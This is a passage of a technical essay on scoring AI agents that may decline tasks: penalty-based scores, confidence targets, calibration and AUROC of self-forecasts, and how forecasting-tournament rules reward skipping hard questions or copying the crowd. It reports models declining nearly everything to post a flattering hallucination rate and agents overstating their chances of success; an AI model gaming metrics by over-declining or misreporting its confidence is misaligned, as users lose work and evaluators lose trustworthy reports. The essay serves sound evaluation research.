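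| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly correct | about 37% | about 10% |
| Score at L = 0 | 59 | 68 |
| Score at L = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score at L = 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Carbon overtakes Fable 5.1 at a penalty of about 0.54, which corresponds to a confidence target of 35%. At a target of 75%, Fable 5.1's lead in knowledge adds almost nothing to its score. The bottom row is only a recalculation, and Fable 5.1 might have declined more questions if the prompt had announced a penalty of 3.

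Anthropic's models were in the opposite position when the benchmark first appeared in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic led the penalised index because its models gave fewer wrong answers. The best models then scored only slightly above zero. The leader now scores 54, even though version 1.1 dropped the questions that had become too easy, so the best models have improved a great deal.

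Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its overall Intelligence Index when it removed three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter. A developer that wants a high overall rank now has a reason to reduce wrong answers, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also uses a net score with a penalty of 1.

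Penalties of this kind remain rare for agents that carry out long tasks. Some benchmarks instead withhold credit for careless work. Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, for example, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages carelessness, but an agent that submits nothing also receives no credit, so L is still zero and the agent should attempt every task.

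### Who sets the penalty

Carbon and Fable 5.1 swap places at a penalty of about 0.54, so whoever sets the penalty can decide the winner. An evaluator with a particular use in mind can calculate the penalty, L, by dividing the loss from a failure by the gain from a success, both measured relative to declining. If a correct software fix saves $200 of an engineer's time and a faulty one costs $600 to find and undo, L is 3.

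A general benchmark has no single use, and the harm from an error varies widely. Kalai and colleagues (2025) note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They argue that the choice of penalty for wrong answers matters less if the question states the penalty. If an agent can adapt to the stated penalty, one agent may be the best at every penalty, and the evaluator could even set penalties at random. If the evaluator keeps the penalty secret, a cautious agent will win under some penalties and a bold agent under others.

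Evaluators should run the evaluation at several confidence targets and publish every result. Kalai and colleagues used 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. They concede that real users rarely state a target, so an evaluator who wants to know how an agent behaves in ordinary use should also run the evaluation with no scoring rule in the prompt.

### Whether declining everything deserves zero

An agent that declines every task scores zero, which can be the highest score when penalties are high. In the 2026 study, all four frontier models, including GPT-5, scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. It seems wrong to rank an agent that does nothing above them.

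But the result is right if failures really are that costly and declining really costs nothing. A user in that position would be better off without the agent. The assumption that usually fails is the second one. When an agent declines a task, someone else has to do it, or it stays undone. If declining costs d points, attempting pays when

p > (L − d)/(1 + L)

With L = 3 and a penalty of d = 0.5 for each declined task, the success probability needed to justify an attempt falls from 75% to 62.5%. An agent that declines all 100 tasks scores −50. B, which declines 50, drops from 22 to −3. A still scores −52 because it attempts everything, but would score 5 if it attempted only the easy tasks. The evaluator has to announce d along with L, because d also affects which tasks an agent should attempt.

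Measures based only on errors are easier to exploit. AA-Omniscience's separate "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among all those it did not get right. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the best rate, 1%. This tiny model presumably knew few of the answers and declined nearly all the other questions. The rate is misleading unless it is reported with accuracy or the net score.

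### Whether models respond to the stated penalty

All of this assumes that an agent changes its behaviour when the penalty for a wrong answer changes. Wang and colleagues found that many models don't. They tested ten models on questions that included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 in the prompt. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to base the decision on their own confidence made almost no difference.

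The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more as the target rose, though not enough to avoid negative scores. But models can also decline more for other reasons. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, which declined 20% of questions on average at a target of 75%. When Moon added one line to the prompt, limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points, so the increase came from the wording rather than the stakes. An evaluator who compared only the two prompts would have concluded that the models had become careful.

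Moon uses two checks that any evaluator can copy by running the same tasks at several targets. Coverage should never rise as the target rises, and an agent should never attempt a task at a high target after declining it at a lower one. Without the extra line, up to 40% of the questions given to a single model failed these checks. (Moon had removed randomness from the models' replies. With ordinary settings, some tasks will fail by chance, so the evaluator needs repeated runs.)

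The models behave this way not only because they don't know their own chances. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. They only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target.

Training can fix much of this. He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions with randomly chosen accuracy targets. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

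He and colleagues trace the failure of an earlier attempt at the same training to one step in the algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to each question, gives each a reward, and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If every answer in a group is either correct or wrong, this division cancels out the size of the penalty, so the model receives the same training signal at a target of 50% as at 90%. He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high targets as training went on, because the large penalties at those targets could otherwise destabilise it.

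For a model without such training, the evaluator can apply the target from outside by asking for a confidence and counting the task as declined when the confidence is too low. This measures the model together with the rule, so the report should label the result that way. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the rule improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale that divides out the size of the penalty. All ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

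An outside threshold is only as good as the confidences it uses. Moon corrected the models' confidences using questions with known answers. When those questions came from the test itself, the outside threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a target of 50%. When they came from a different set of trivia questions, it did worse than the prompt at a target of 75%.

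## Testing whether the agent knows which tasks it can do

A penalised score can show that an agent chose its tasks badly, but not whether it misjudged its chances or judged them well and ignored the penalty. To find out, the evaluator can ask the agent for its probability of success before each task and have it attempt them all, which gives the same data as for a risk-coverage curve. The forecast and the attempt should be in separate sessions so that forecasting does not affect the work. The request for a forecast also has to state the limits on the attempt, such as one try and $20, because the chance of success depends on them.

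The results give two measures of selection skill. Overconfidence is the agent's average stated probability of success minus its actual success rate. Discrimination is the agent's ability to give higher probabilities to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail.

### Overconfidence and discrimination

Suppose Agent A, which solved 62 of its 100 tasks, had forecast a 95% chance of success on every easy task, 80% on every medium task and 60% on every hard task. Its average forecast would be 83.5%, so it would be overconfident by 21.5 percentage points.

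The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen task the agent solved had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task it failed, with a tie counting as half. Random forecasts score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A's 62 successes and 38 failures make 2,356 pairs. The solved task has the higher forecast in 1,755 of them and 486 are ties, so A's AUROC is 0.85.

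Only the order of the forecasts affects the AUROC. If A lowered every forecast by 21.5 points, its overconfidence would disappear and its AUROC would stay at 0.85. An agent that gave every task a 62% chance of success would have no overconfidence either, but its AUROC would be 0.5. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn that such an agent can look well calibrated while giving no information about which answers are wrong.

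Luck limits the AUROC too. If each easy task has a 90% chance of success, each medium task 50% and each hard task 10%, no forecaster could expect to score above 0.85 with forecasts made before the attempts. Finlay and colleagues therefore judge a forecast made before reasoning against the model's success rate over repeated attempts, and a forecast made after answering against that one answer. An evaluator who can run several attempts per task should do the same. The AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks, because almost any agent can tell trivial tasks from impossible ones. AUROCs from different task pools are therefore not comparable.

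### Forecasts on short programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran this test in the first of their three experiments, using the 1,140 short Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each task in a single attempt, and warned that a failure would be a very serious mistake. They had the models do the tasks in a separate prompt.

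Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete (AUROC above 0.5). More capable models were not generally better on either measure. In the Claude family, however, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

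### Choosing among paid contracts

The second experiment, with the nine $1 contracts, tested how models use their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues used the 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts can follow 512 different patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and each model went through one trial of each pattern. Two models released later got slightly different tasks. An agent that always knew which tasks it could solve would accept only the solvable half and earn $0.50 per contract on average.

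For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it found out whether its code had passed and then saw the next offer. The models' choices were consistent with their stated probabilities. At any given level of profit, each model accepted nearly all the contracts above some probability threshold and declined nearly all those below it. The models were also somewhat risk averse, so they generally accepted only at better than even odds.

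The models still chose badly because they overestimated their chances of success. Even by the ninth contract, every model gave itself an average chance above 50%, although it could do only half the tasks.

Forecasts and choices may have matched partly because each model wrote its probability and its decision on the same line. Other evidence shows that models follow statements of confidence whether or not they are well founded. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted one sentence into the reasoning of nine open-weight models just before they chose between answering a question and calling a tool for help. The sentence was either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The median model called the tool 20.6 percentage points more often after the sentence of doubt. But the changed decisions were only 2 percentage points more likely than randomly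 chosen changes to suit what the model could do unaided.

### Why profit cannot separate caution from insight

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, although their AUROCs rose only slightly. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts. Sonnet 3.5, which cut its acceptances to about half, did not improve its discrimination. The models were told in their instructions that past failures were a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more judicious.

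When half the contracts are solvable, the expected profit per contract is

(a − b)/2

where a is the share of solvable contracts the agent accepts and b is the share of unsolvable ones. Declining at random lowers a and b equally and gains nothing. But if an agent's forecasts already contain some information, it can gain just by lowering all of them, because the contracts it then declines are mostly unsolvable.

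Suppose two agents each see 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable contracts, and accept any contract to which they give more than a 50% chance.

- Agent C gives 90% to 30 of the solvable contracts and 15 of the unsolvable ones, and 70% to all the others. After some failures, it lowers every forecast by 30 points.
- Agent D gives 90% to everything. It then learns to recognise 15 of the unsolvable contracts, and gives those 30%.

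| | C before | C after | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts accepted | 100 | 45 | 100 | 85 |
| Profit | $0 | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Average forecast | 79% | 49% | 90% | 81% |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Both agents gain $15, but C has only become more cautious, while D has learned more about which tasks it can do. If 90 of the 100 contracts were solvable and both agents kept their new habits, C would earn $51 and D would earn $83. C's caution would lose it money in that case, because accepting every contract would earn $80.

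The ROC curve, which plots a against b for every threshold the agent might use, shows the same distinction. An agent that becomes more cautious moves along its curve, but the curve only rises if the agent gets better at telling which tasks it can do.

When a change of prompt lowers an agent's forecasts, an evaluator can also check whether they fell more on the tasks the agent failed than on those it solved. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to review finished software fixes, telling them to look for bugs instead of asking whether the fix was correct. This lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's probabilities by 12 points on bad fixes and 11 points on good ones, so the change was almost entirely general caution. Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 points on bad fixes and 8 on good ones, which suggests some ability to tell them apart, although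 with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

### Knowing the task or knowing oneself

The contract experiment left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. On the remaining tasks, a model could have chosen perfectly by knowing what language models in general find hard, without knowing anything about its own strengths.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models know their own abilities by asking 20 of them whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. When one model said yes and another said no, the difference barely predicted which would do better. Among models of similar accuracy, it predicted nothing except on one mathematics benchmark. The researchers also asked a few models the same questions 20 times each and compared those answers with the average answer of all the models. In six of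 seven comparisons, the average predicted a model's success better than the model's own answers did. On mathematics problems, for example, GPT-4o's own answers predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.74 for the average.

On one command-line task in *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), the large model GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B solved it in none.

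An evaluator can repeat Moran and Whiting's comparison by collecting forecasts for the same tasks from several other models. If the average of those forecasts predicts the agent's results as well as the agent's own forecasts do, the agent can judge how hard tasks are but has not shown that it knows its own abilities. Judging difficulty can still be enough to choose tasks well, but the evaluator could get the same benefit from a difficulty rating.

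### Reasoning models may solve the task first

The mathematics benchmark only appeared to be an exception. Reasoning models write out their working before they reply. When Moran and Whiting asked them whether they could solve a problem, many solved it before answering, so their "forecasts" were reports on attempts they had already made.

Barkan and colleagues avoided this in their first two experiments by setting the reasoning budget to zero. But that meant they tested a weaker agent than the one people use, and its self-knowledge may also differ.

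Whether solving the task first is a problem depends on the purpose of the forecast. If thinking takes little compute and a wrong submission does serious harm, the agent should work out the answer before deciding whether to submit it. But if the forecast is meant to save the compute an attempt would use, a forecast that uses just as much is useless. The evaluator should therefore limit the compute allowed for the forecast and report how much the agent used.

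Longer tasks also help, because an agent cannot finish them by reasoning alone. Before the attempt, Kaddour and colleagues let the forecasting agent read the software it would have to change, but not edit it or run any code.

### Forecasts during longer tasks

For their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks involve fixing reported faults in real software. They ran 499 of them because one had a technical problem. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command or some Python code. After every call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers could include reasoning models because the tasks were too long for a model to solve while making a forecast.

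For most models, forecasts did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, contrary to expectations. Of ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only four models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models got better at this at first, then became worse than they were at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

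In later tests, forecasts made partway through a task were consistently weak, but whether confidence rose or fell varied from test to test. Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of the model watch the work. Its confidence fell between the first and last checks on 97% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The drop was similar whether or not the work succeeded.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on research questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of only about 0.60 halfway through an attempt and 0.85 at the end. The researchers attribute the low halfway figure partly to changes of direction, which happened 8.5 times per attempt on one benchmark, so early confidence often referred to a line of search the agent later dropped. The 0.85 measures how well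 a model judges finished work, so it is not evidence that the model can choose tasks.

### Whether newer agents do better

Three studies from 2026 asked newer agents for a forecast before each attempt. All seven agents were overconfident.

| Agent | Tasks | Success rate | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 100 software fixes | 35% | 35 points | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | the same | 22% | 77 points | 0.53 |
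| Claude Opus 4.5 | the same | 27% | 37 points | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 command-line tasks | 73% | 13 points | – |
| Tmax-9B | the same | 55% | 22 points | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | the same | 42% | 38 points | – |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 10% | 51 points | 0.71 |

The top three rows come from Kaddour and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast was 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another. The other two AUROCs are above 0.5, the chance level, but their 95% intervals extend down to about that level, from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5.

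Suvarna and colleagues, who reported the command-line results, also ran a harder benchmark. All three models lowered their forecasts on it, but their success rates fell further, so their overconfidence grew by two or three points.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) let a model pick its own tasks. It listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and put its chance of settling each one at 50% or more. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87, but its forecasts implied 54. If each success had earned a point and each failure had lost one, its forecasts would have justified attempting all 87, but the net score would have been −69.

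The ranking was still useful. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more (24%), and 5 of the other 70 (7%). Attempting only the top 17 would have produced nearly half the solutions from a fifth of the attempts. However, the model settled only nine conjectures in total, and several of those were closely related. With so few successes, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the AUROC at roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The pool also contains no conjectures that the model rated below 50%, so the result doesn't show how well the model can tell promising conjectures from hopeless ones.

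Like the agents in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, these newer agents overestimate their chances of success and rank tasks only moderately well at best. None of the three studies repeated the contracts, so they don't show whether newer agents choose better after a few failures. Each study also either predates GPT-6 Astra or leaves it out.

Training can improve the forecasts, at least in small models. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for stating a confidence close to the eventual outcome of its task. In a simulated household, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 points to under 12. After training, the agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, which is the ability that matters for choosing tasks. It was much less able to tell which of several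 attempts at the same task would succeed.

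## Scoring forecasts on questions the agent picks

Some agents forecast events in the world instead of their own success. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people and AI agents give probabilities for elections, company results and weather records, and they can usually choose which questions to answer. The standard scores give a forecaster reason to be honest on the questions it answers, but also to avoid hard questions, even if its forecasts are perfect.

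### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. A fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six. A forecaster who says 17% can expect to score 0.72, but one who says 5% can expect 0.80, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

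Most forecasting contests use one of two proper rules:

- The Brier score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.
- The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is zero.

It takes only a few lines to show that the Brier score is proper. Let q be the true probability. The event happens with probability q, which gives a score of (1 − f)², and otherwise the score is f². The expected score is therefore

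q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²
= q − 2qf + f²
= q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when f = q. If the forecaster doesn't know q, the same argument works with its own belief in place of q, so it should report that belief. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls the first term "irreducible randomness" because it is the same for everyone who answers the question.

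For the log score, the expected value is q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f), which is highest at f = q. This score is much harsher on confident mistakes. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't, whereas under the Brier score the same mistake costs less than 0.02 extra. A forecast of 0% for something that happens would score minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. (The log score also has a close link to betting, because it tracks how fast a bettor's money grows.)

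A small change can make a proper scoring rule improper. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, converts the average Brier score into a "Brier Index", which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first wrote that the index was proper, like the Brier score, and corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, an agent that thinks an event is 70% likely gets its best expected index by reporting 100%. The problem nearly disappears with ten or more independent questions. It doesn't affect ForecastBench's rankings, because the conversion comes after the averaging and preserves their order.

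### Why a perfect forecaster should skip questions

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent gets its best expected score on a given question by reporting the probability it believes, but the rule doesn't govern which questions the agent answers. With the Brier score, where lower is better, even a perfect forecast of an event with probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q). This is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.16 for an event with a 20% or 80% chance, and about 0.05 for one with a 5% chance. Better forecasting can't reduce this minimum, but an agent can reduce it by choosing questions whose outcomes are more certain.

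*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even when it knows that probability exactly, because its expected score there is worse than 0.16. A forecaster with an average of p(1 − p) should skip everything between p and 1 − p, so better forecasters should skip more. At an average of 0.09, the range is 10% to 90%. Skipping also improves the average, which widens the range again, until the forecaster answers only the most predictable questions in the pool.

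Some forecasts worsen a forecaster's average score whether or not the event happens. If the average is b², with b below one half, any forecast between b and 1 − b will do this. For example, if the average is 0.16, b is 0.4. A forecast of 45% then scores 0.20 if the event doesn't happen and 0.30 if it does, both worse than 0.16. An agent that believes the probability is 45% will therefore worsen its average by reporting that belief.

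The log score has the same flaw. A perfect forecast of a 20% event has an expected log score of −0.50, and a perfect forecast of a coin toss has −0.69. An agent averaging −0.50 can therefore protect its score by skipping events in the same range, 20% to 80%.

Suppose a pool has 50 questions about events with a 5% chance and 50 about events with a 50% chance. Agent E knows every probability exactly and answers all 100 questions. Agent F says 15% on each of the 5% questions and skips the rest. E's expected average Brier score is 0.149 and F's is 0.058, where lower is better. F scores far better even though every one of its forecasts was 10 percentage points too high.

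The penalties for failed tasks discussed earlier also give agents a reason to decline, but the evaluator chooses the threshold for declining. With an average Brier score, the threshold depends on each agent's own record, so one agent can have an incentive to answer a question that another has an incentive to skip. Sempere and Lawsen argue that evaluators who need answers to particular questions should not reward skill at finding easier ones.

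### Scores relative to the crowd

A common correction is to subtract the crowd's score on the same question, so that a mediocre score on a question everyone finds hard counts little against the forecaster. For example, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared each forecast in a geopolitical tournament with the median of the 11 forecasts before it.

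If the evaluator averages these relative scores, an agent can still raise its average by skipping questions where it expects to beat the crowd by less than it usually does. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen. A forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters typically beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so this perfect forecast would lower a good forecaster's average. They add that the incentive isn't always harmful, since it can direct attention to questions on which the crowd is badly wrong.

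If the evaluator adds up the relative scores instead, skipping a question adds nothing and every small improvement on the crowd counts. But an agent can then gain by copying the crowd. If three forecasters say 10%, 20% and 60%, for example, their average forecast is 30%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three Brier scores | 0.537 | 0.137 |
| Brier score of a forecast of 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 |
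| Gain from copying the average | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The gain equals the variance of the crowd's forecasts, so it is the same either way. An agent that has no information about the question gains whenever the forecasters disagree, and never loses.

The gain from copying can be large. Metaculus's main relative measure, the Peer score, is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, the site's community prediction, a median of all forecasts weighted towards recent ones, has an average Peer score of 14.8. It has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Copying also makes the crowd less useful. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who copy forecasts to collect points tend not to update them, so the crowd responds more slowly to news.

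An evaluator can remove the free gain from copying the crowd by scoring each agent against the crowd's combined forecast instead of against the other forecasters' scores. Copying then earns zero, the same as skipping the question. Metaculus used a score of this kind in its tournaments until March 2024. But a crowd's median is more accurate than most of its members, so most forecasters could expect to score higher by skipping questions.

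### How Metaculus scores its AI tournaments

Metaculus now sums Peer scores in its tournaments and prevents copying by hiding the crowd's forecasts. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI agents, each question stayed open for 90 minutes, and the agents could not see one another's forecasts or those of the professional forecasters. A missing forecast scores zero. Each agent's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of its total score, so an agent with twice another's total gets four times as much. Agents with negative totals get nothing.

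An agent that trusts its own probabilities has no reason to skip a question under these rules. If it reports those probabilities, it expects to score at least as well as anyone else, so it never expects a negative Peer score. Skipping makes sense only if the agent thinks the other forecasters know more.

Summing scores instead of averaging them changes the ranking. The tournament had 297 scored questions. One agent answered 51 of them and had a top-five average but finished 41st. Another answered 137, also had a top-five average, and finished 21st. Metaculus ranks by the sum because an agent with few forecasts may have been lucky. This is a good reason, but it means that the number of questions answered strongly affects rank, even among the leaders. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points on 228 questions and finished behind manticAI, which averaged 16.0 on 293.

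The choice between a sum and an average also affects one of the tournament's main findings. Metaculus ranked forecasters by sum, and nine of the ten professionals beat every individual agent on the 99 questions they shared. Preseen-Chestnut, an agent that answered 71 of those questions, averaged 23.2, higher than the averages of six professionals. The 95% interval for its average runs from 11 to 35, so it may well not be a better forecaster than those six, but part of its deficit in the sum came from missing 28 questions.

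Agents don't always miss questions by choice. Metaculus says many agents missed questions because a service went down or they formatted a reply badly. Its system also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so an agent's worst numeric forecasts score zero instead of a large negative number.

Metaculus also keeps a leaderboard on its main site that averages Peer scores, for forecasters who research a few questions deeply. A second leaderboard sums scores measured against chance, which suits people who answer almost everything. Publishing both is sensible because a forecaster who ranks high on one and low on the other has probably been selective.

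### Filling in missing forecasts

The most direct fix is to give every agent the same questions and score it on all of them. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes a benchmark like this, with 1,907 questions about events that have already happened. The agents research the questions on a frozen copy of the internet, so they can't look up the answers.

Agents still skip some questions, and the evaluator has to decide how to score those. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in the crowd's median for each question a forecaster skips, then averaging the scores over the whole list. This gives forecasters a reason to answer when they see that the median is wrong. But a forecaster who answers nothing gets the crowd's score, which is usually good, and the first people to answer a question get no credit for being first.

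The other obvious choice is to fill in blanks with a forecast of 50%. A blank then gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, and an agent can expect to score at least as well by stating its real belief.

The table gives expected scores for agents E and F, and for an agent that answers nothing. We assume the crowd forecasts 10% on the 5% questions and 40% on the 50% questions, and we measure relative scores against those forecasts. Lower scores are better in every row.

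| | E (perfect, answers all) | F (10 points too high, answers half) | Answers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score on answered questions | 0.149 | 0.058 | undefined |
| Average relative to the crowd | −0.006 | +0.008 | undefined |
| Sum relative to the crowd | −0.63 | +0.38 | 0 |
| Average over the list, gaps filled with the crowd's forecast | 0.149 | 0.159 | 0.155 |
| Average over the list, gaps filled with 50% | 0.149 | 0.154 | 0.250 |

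Only the top row puts F ahead of E. But when the crowd's forecasts fill the gaps, the agent that answers nothing beats F. Filling the gaps with 50% puts that agent last, where most evaluators would want it. It also happens to give F perfect forecasts on the questions it skipped, so even this rule can overrate an agent that skips only toss-ups. The report should state how many forecasts the evaluator filled in.

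### How ForecastBench handles gaps and difficulty

ForecastBench publishes a new list of 500 questions every two weeks, and agents have one day to submit their forecasts (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*). Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices. Dominus (2026, *The Copier Line*) found from the benchmark's code and data that a model needs 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard, and that ForecastBench fills missing forecasts with 50%.

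Leaving even 5% of questions blank can matter. Dominus calculates that market prices have an average Brier score of about 0.077 on these questions. If an agent matched those prices but left a random 5% of the market questions blank, the blanks would raise its average score by about 0.009. That is almost twice the gap between the best AI system and the superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments.

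Every agent in a round gets the same list of questions, but the lists differ between rounds, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. On its main leaderboard, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the agent's on each market question, and it uses a statistical model to adjust scores on the data questions.

This makes the market score relative, and an agent can score well by copying here too. ForecastBench shows agents a market price from ten days before the deadline. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. By Dominus's calculation for August 2026, an agent that submitted the price it saw would have scored 70.9 on the market questions, at least as high as three quarters of the leaderboard.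 The superforecasters scored 75.6 and the best AI system 76.6. Dominus recommends printing the copier's score on the leaderboard, which would take little work and show readers how much each agent adds to the price.

The index also moves when nobody's forecasts have changed. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, but their market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Before converting to the index, ForecastBench adds back the market's average error across all its questions, and that average had risen. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable.

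Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, also objects to the comparison in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* because the AI systems have answered entirely different questions from the superforecasters. The comparison therefore depends on the adjustment for difficulty, which is probably imperfect. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so the mix of questions that each forecaster faced can still affect its score. However, Dominus estimates that this made almost no difference to the superforecasters' result.

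### When the outcome changes a question's weight

Agents often choose both what to forecast and when, and may revise a forecast several times. Contests therefore average each forecaster's score over time. Sempere and Lawsen show that the way Good Judgment Open and similar sites did this rewarded dishonesty.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". The sites divided the total score by the time the question was actually open. If the event happened, the first two weeks counted as the whole question. If it didn't, they counted for 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who says f for those two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

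0.1(1 − f)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × f²

This is lowest at f = 74%, although the true probability is 10%. A shorter early period can make the distortion larger, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% may do best by entering nearly 100%.

Fixing each day's weight in advance removes this flaw. Metaculus divides the sum of the daily scores by the question's planned length and scores the days after an early resolution as zero. New users sometimes complain that they got few points for being right, but the rule stays proper. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during a tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, but that other participants had outvoted it. An evaluator can also avoid the problem by taking every forecast at a single announced time, as Metaculus does in its AI tournaments.

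### Why the winner may not be the best forecaster

Even if every contestant answers every question honestly, the winner of a large tournament may be far from the best forecaster. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. The best contestant's forecasts were exactly right, the worst contestant's were wrong by about 30 percentage points, and the other contestants' errors were evenly spaced between those two. Each error was randomly too high or too low.

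The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best contestants never won. These top contestants made nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same scores. The less accurate contestants scored worse on average, but their scores varied much more, and there were so many of them that some happened to err toward the actual outcome on most questions.

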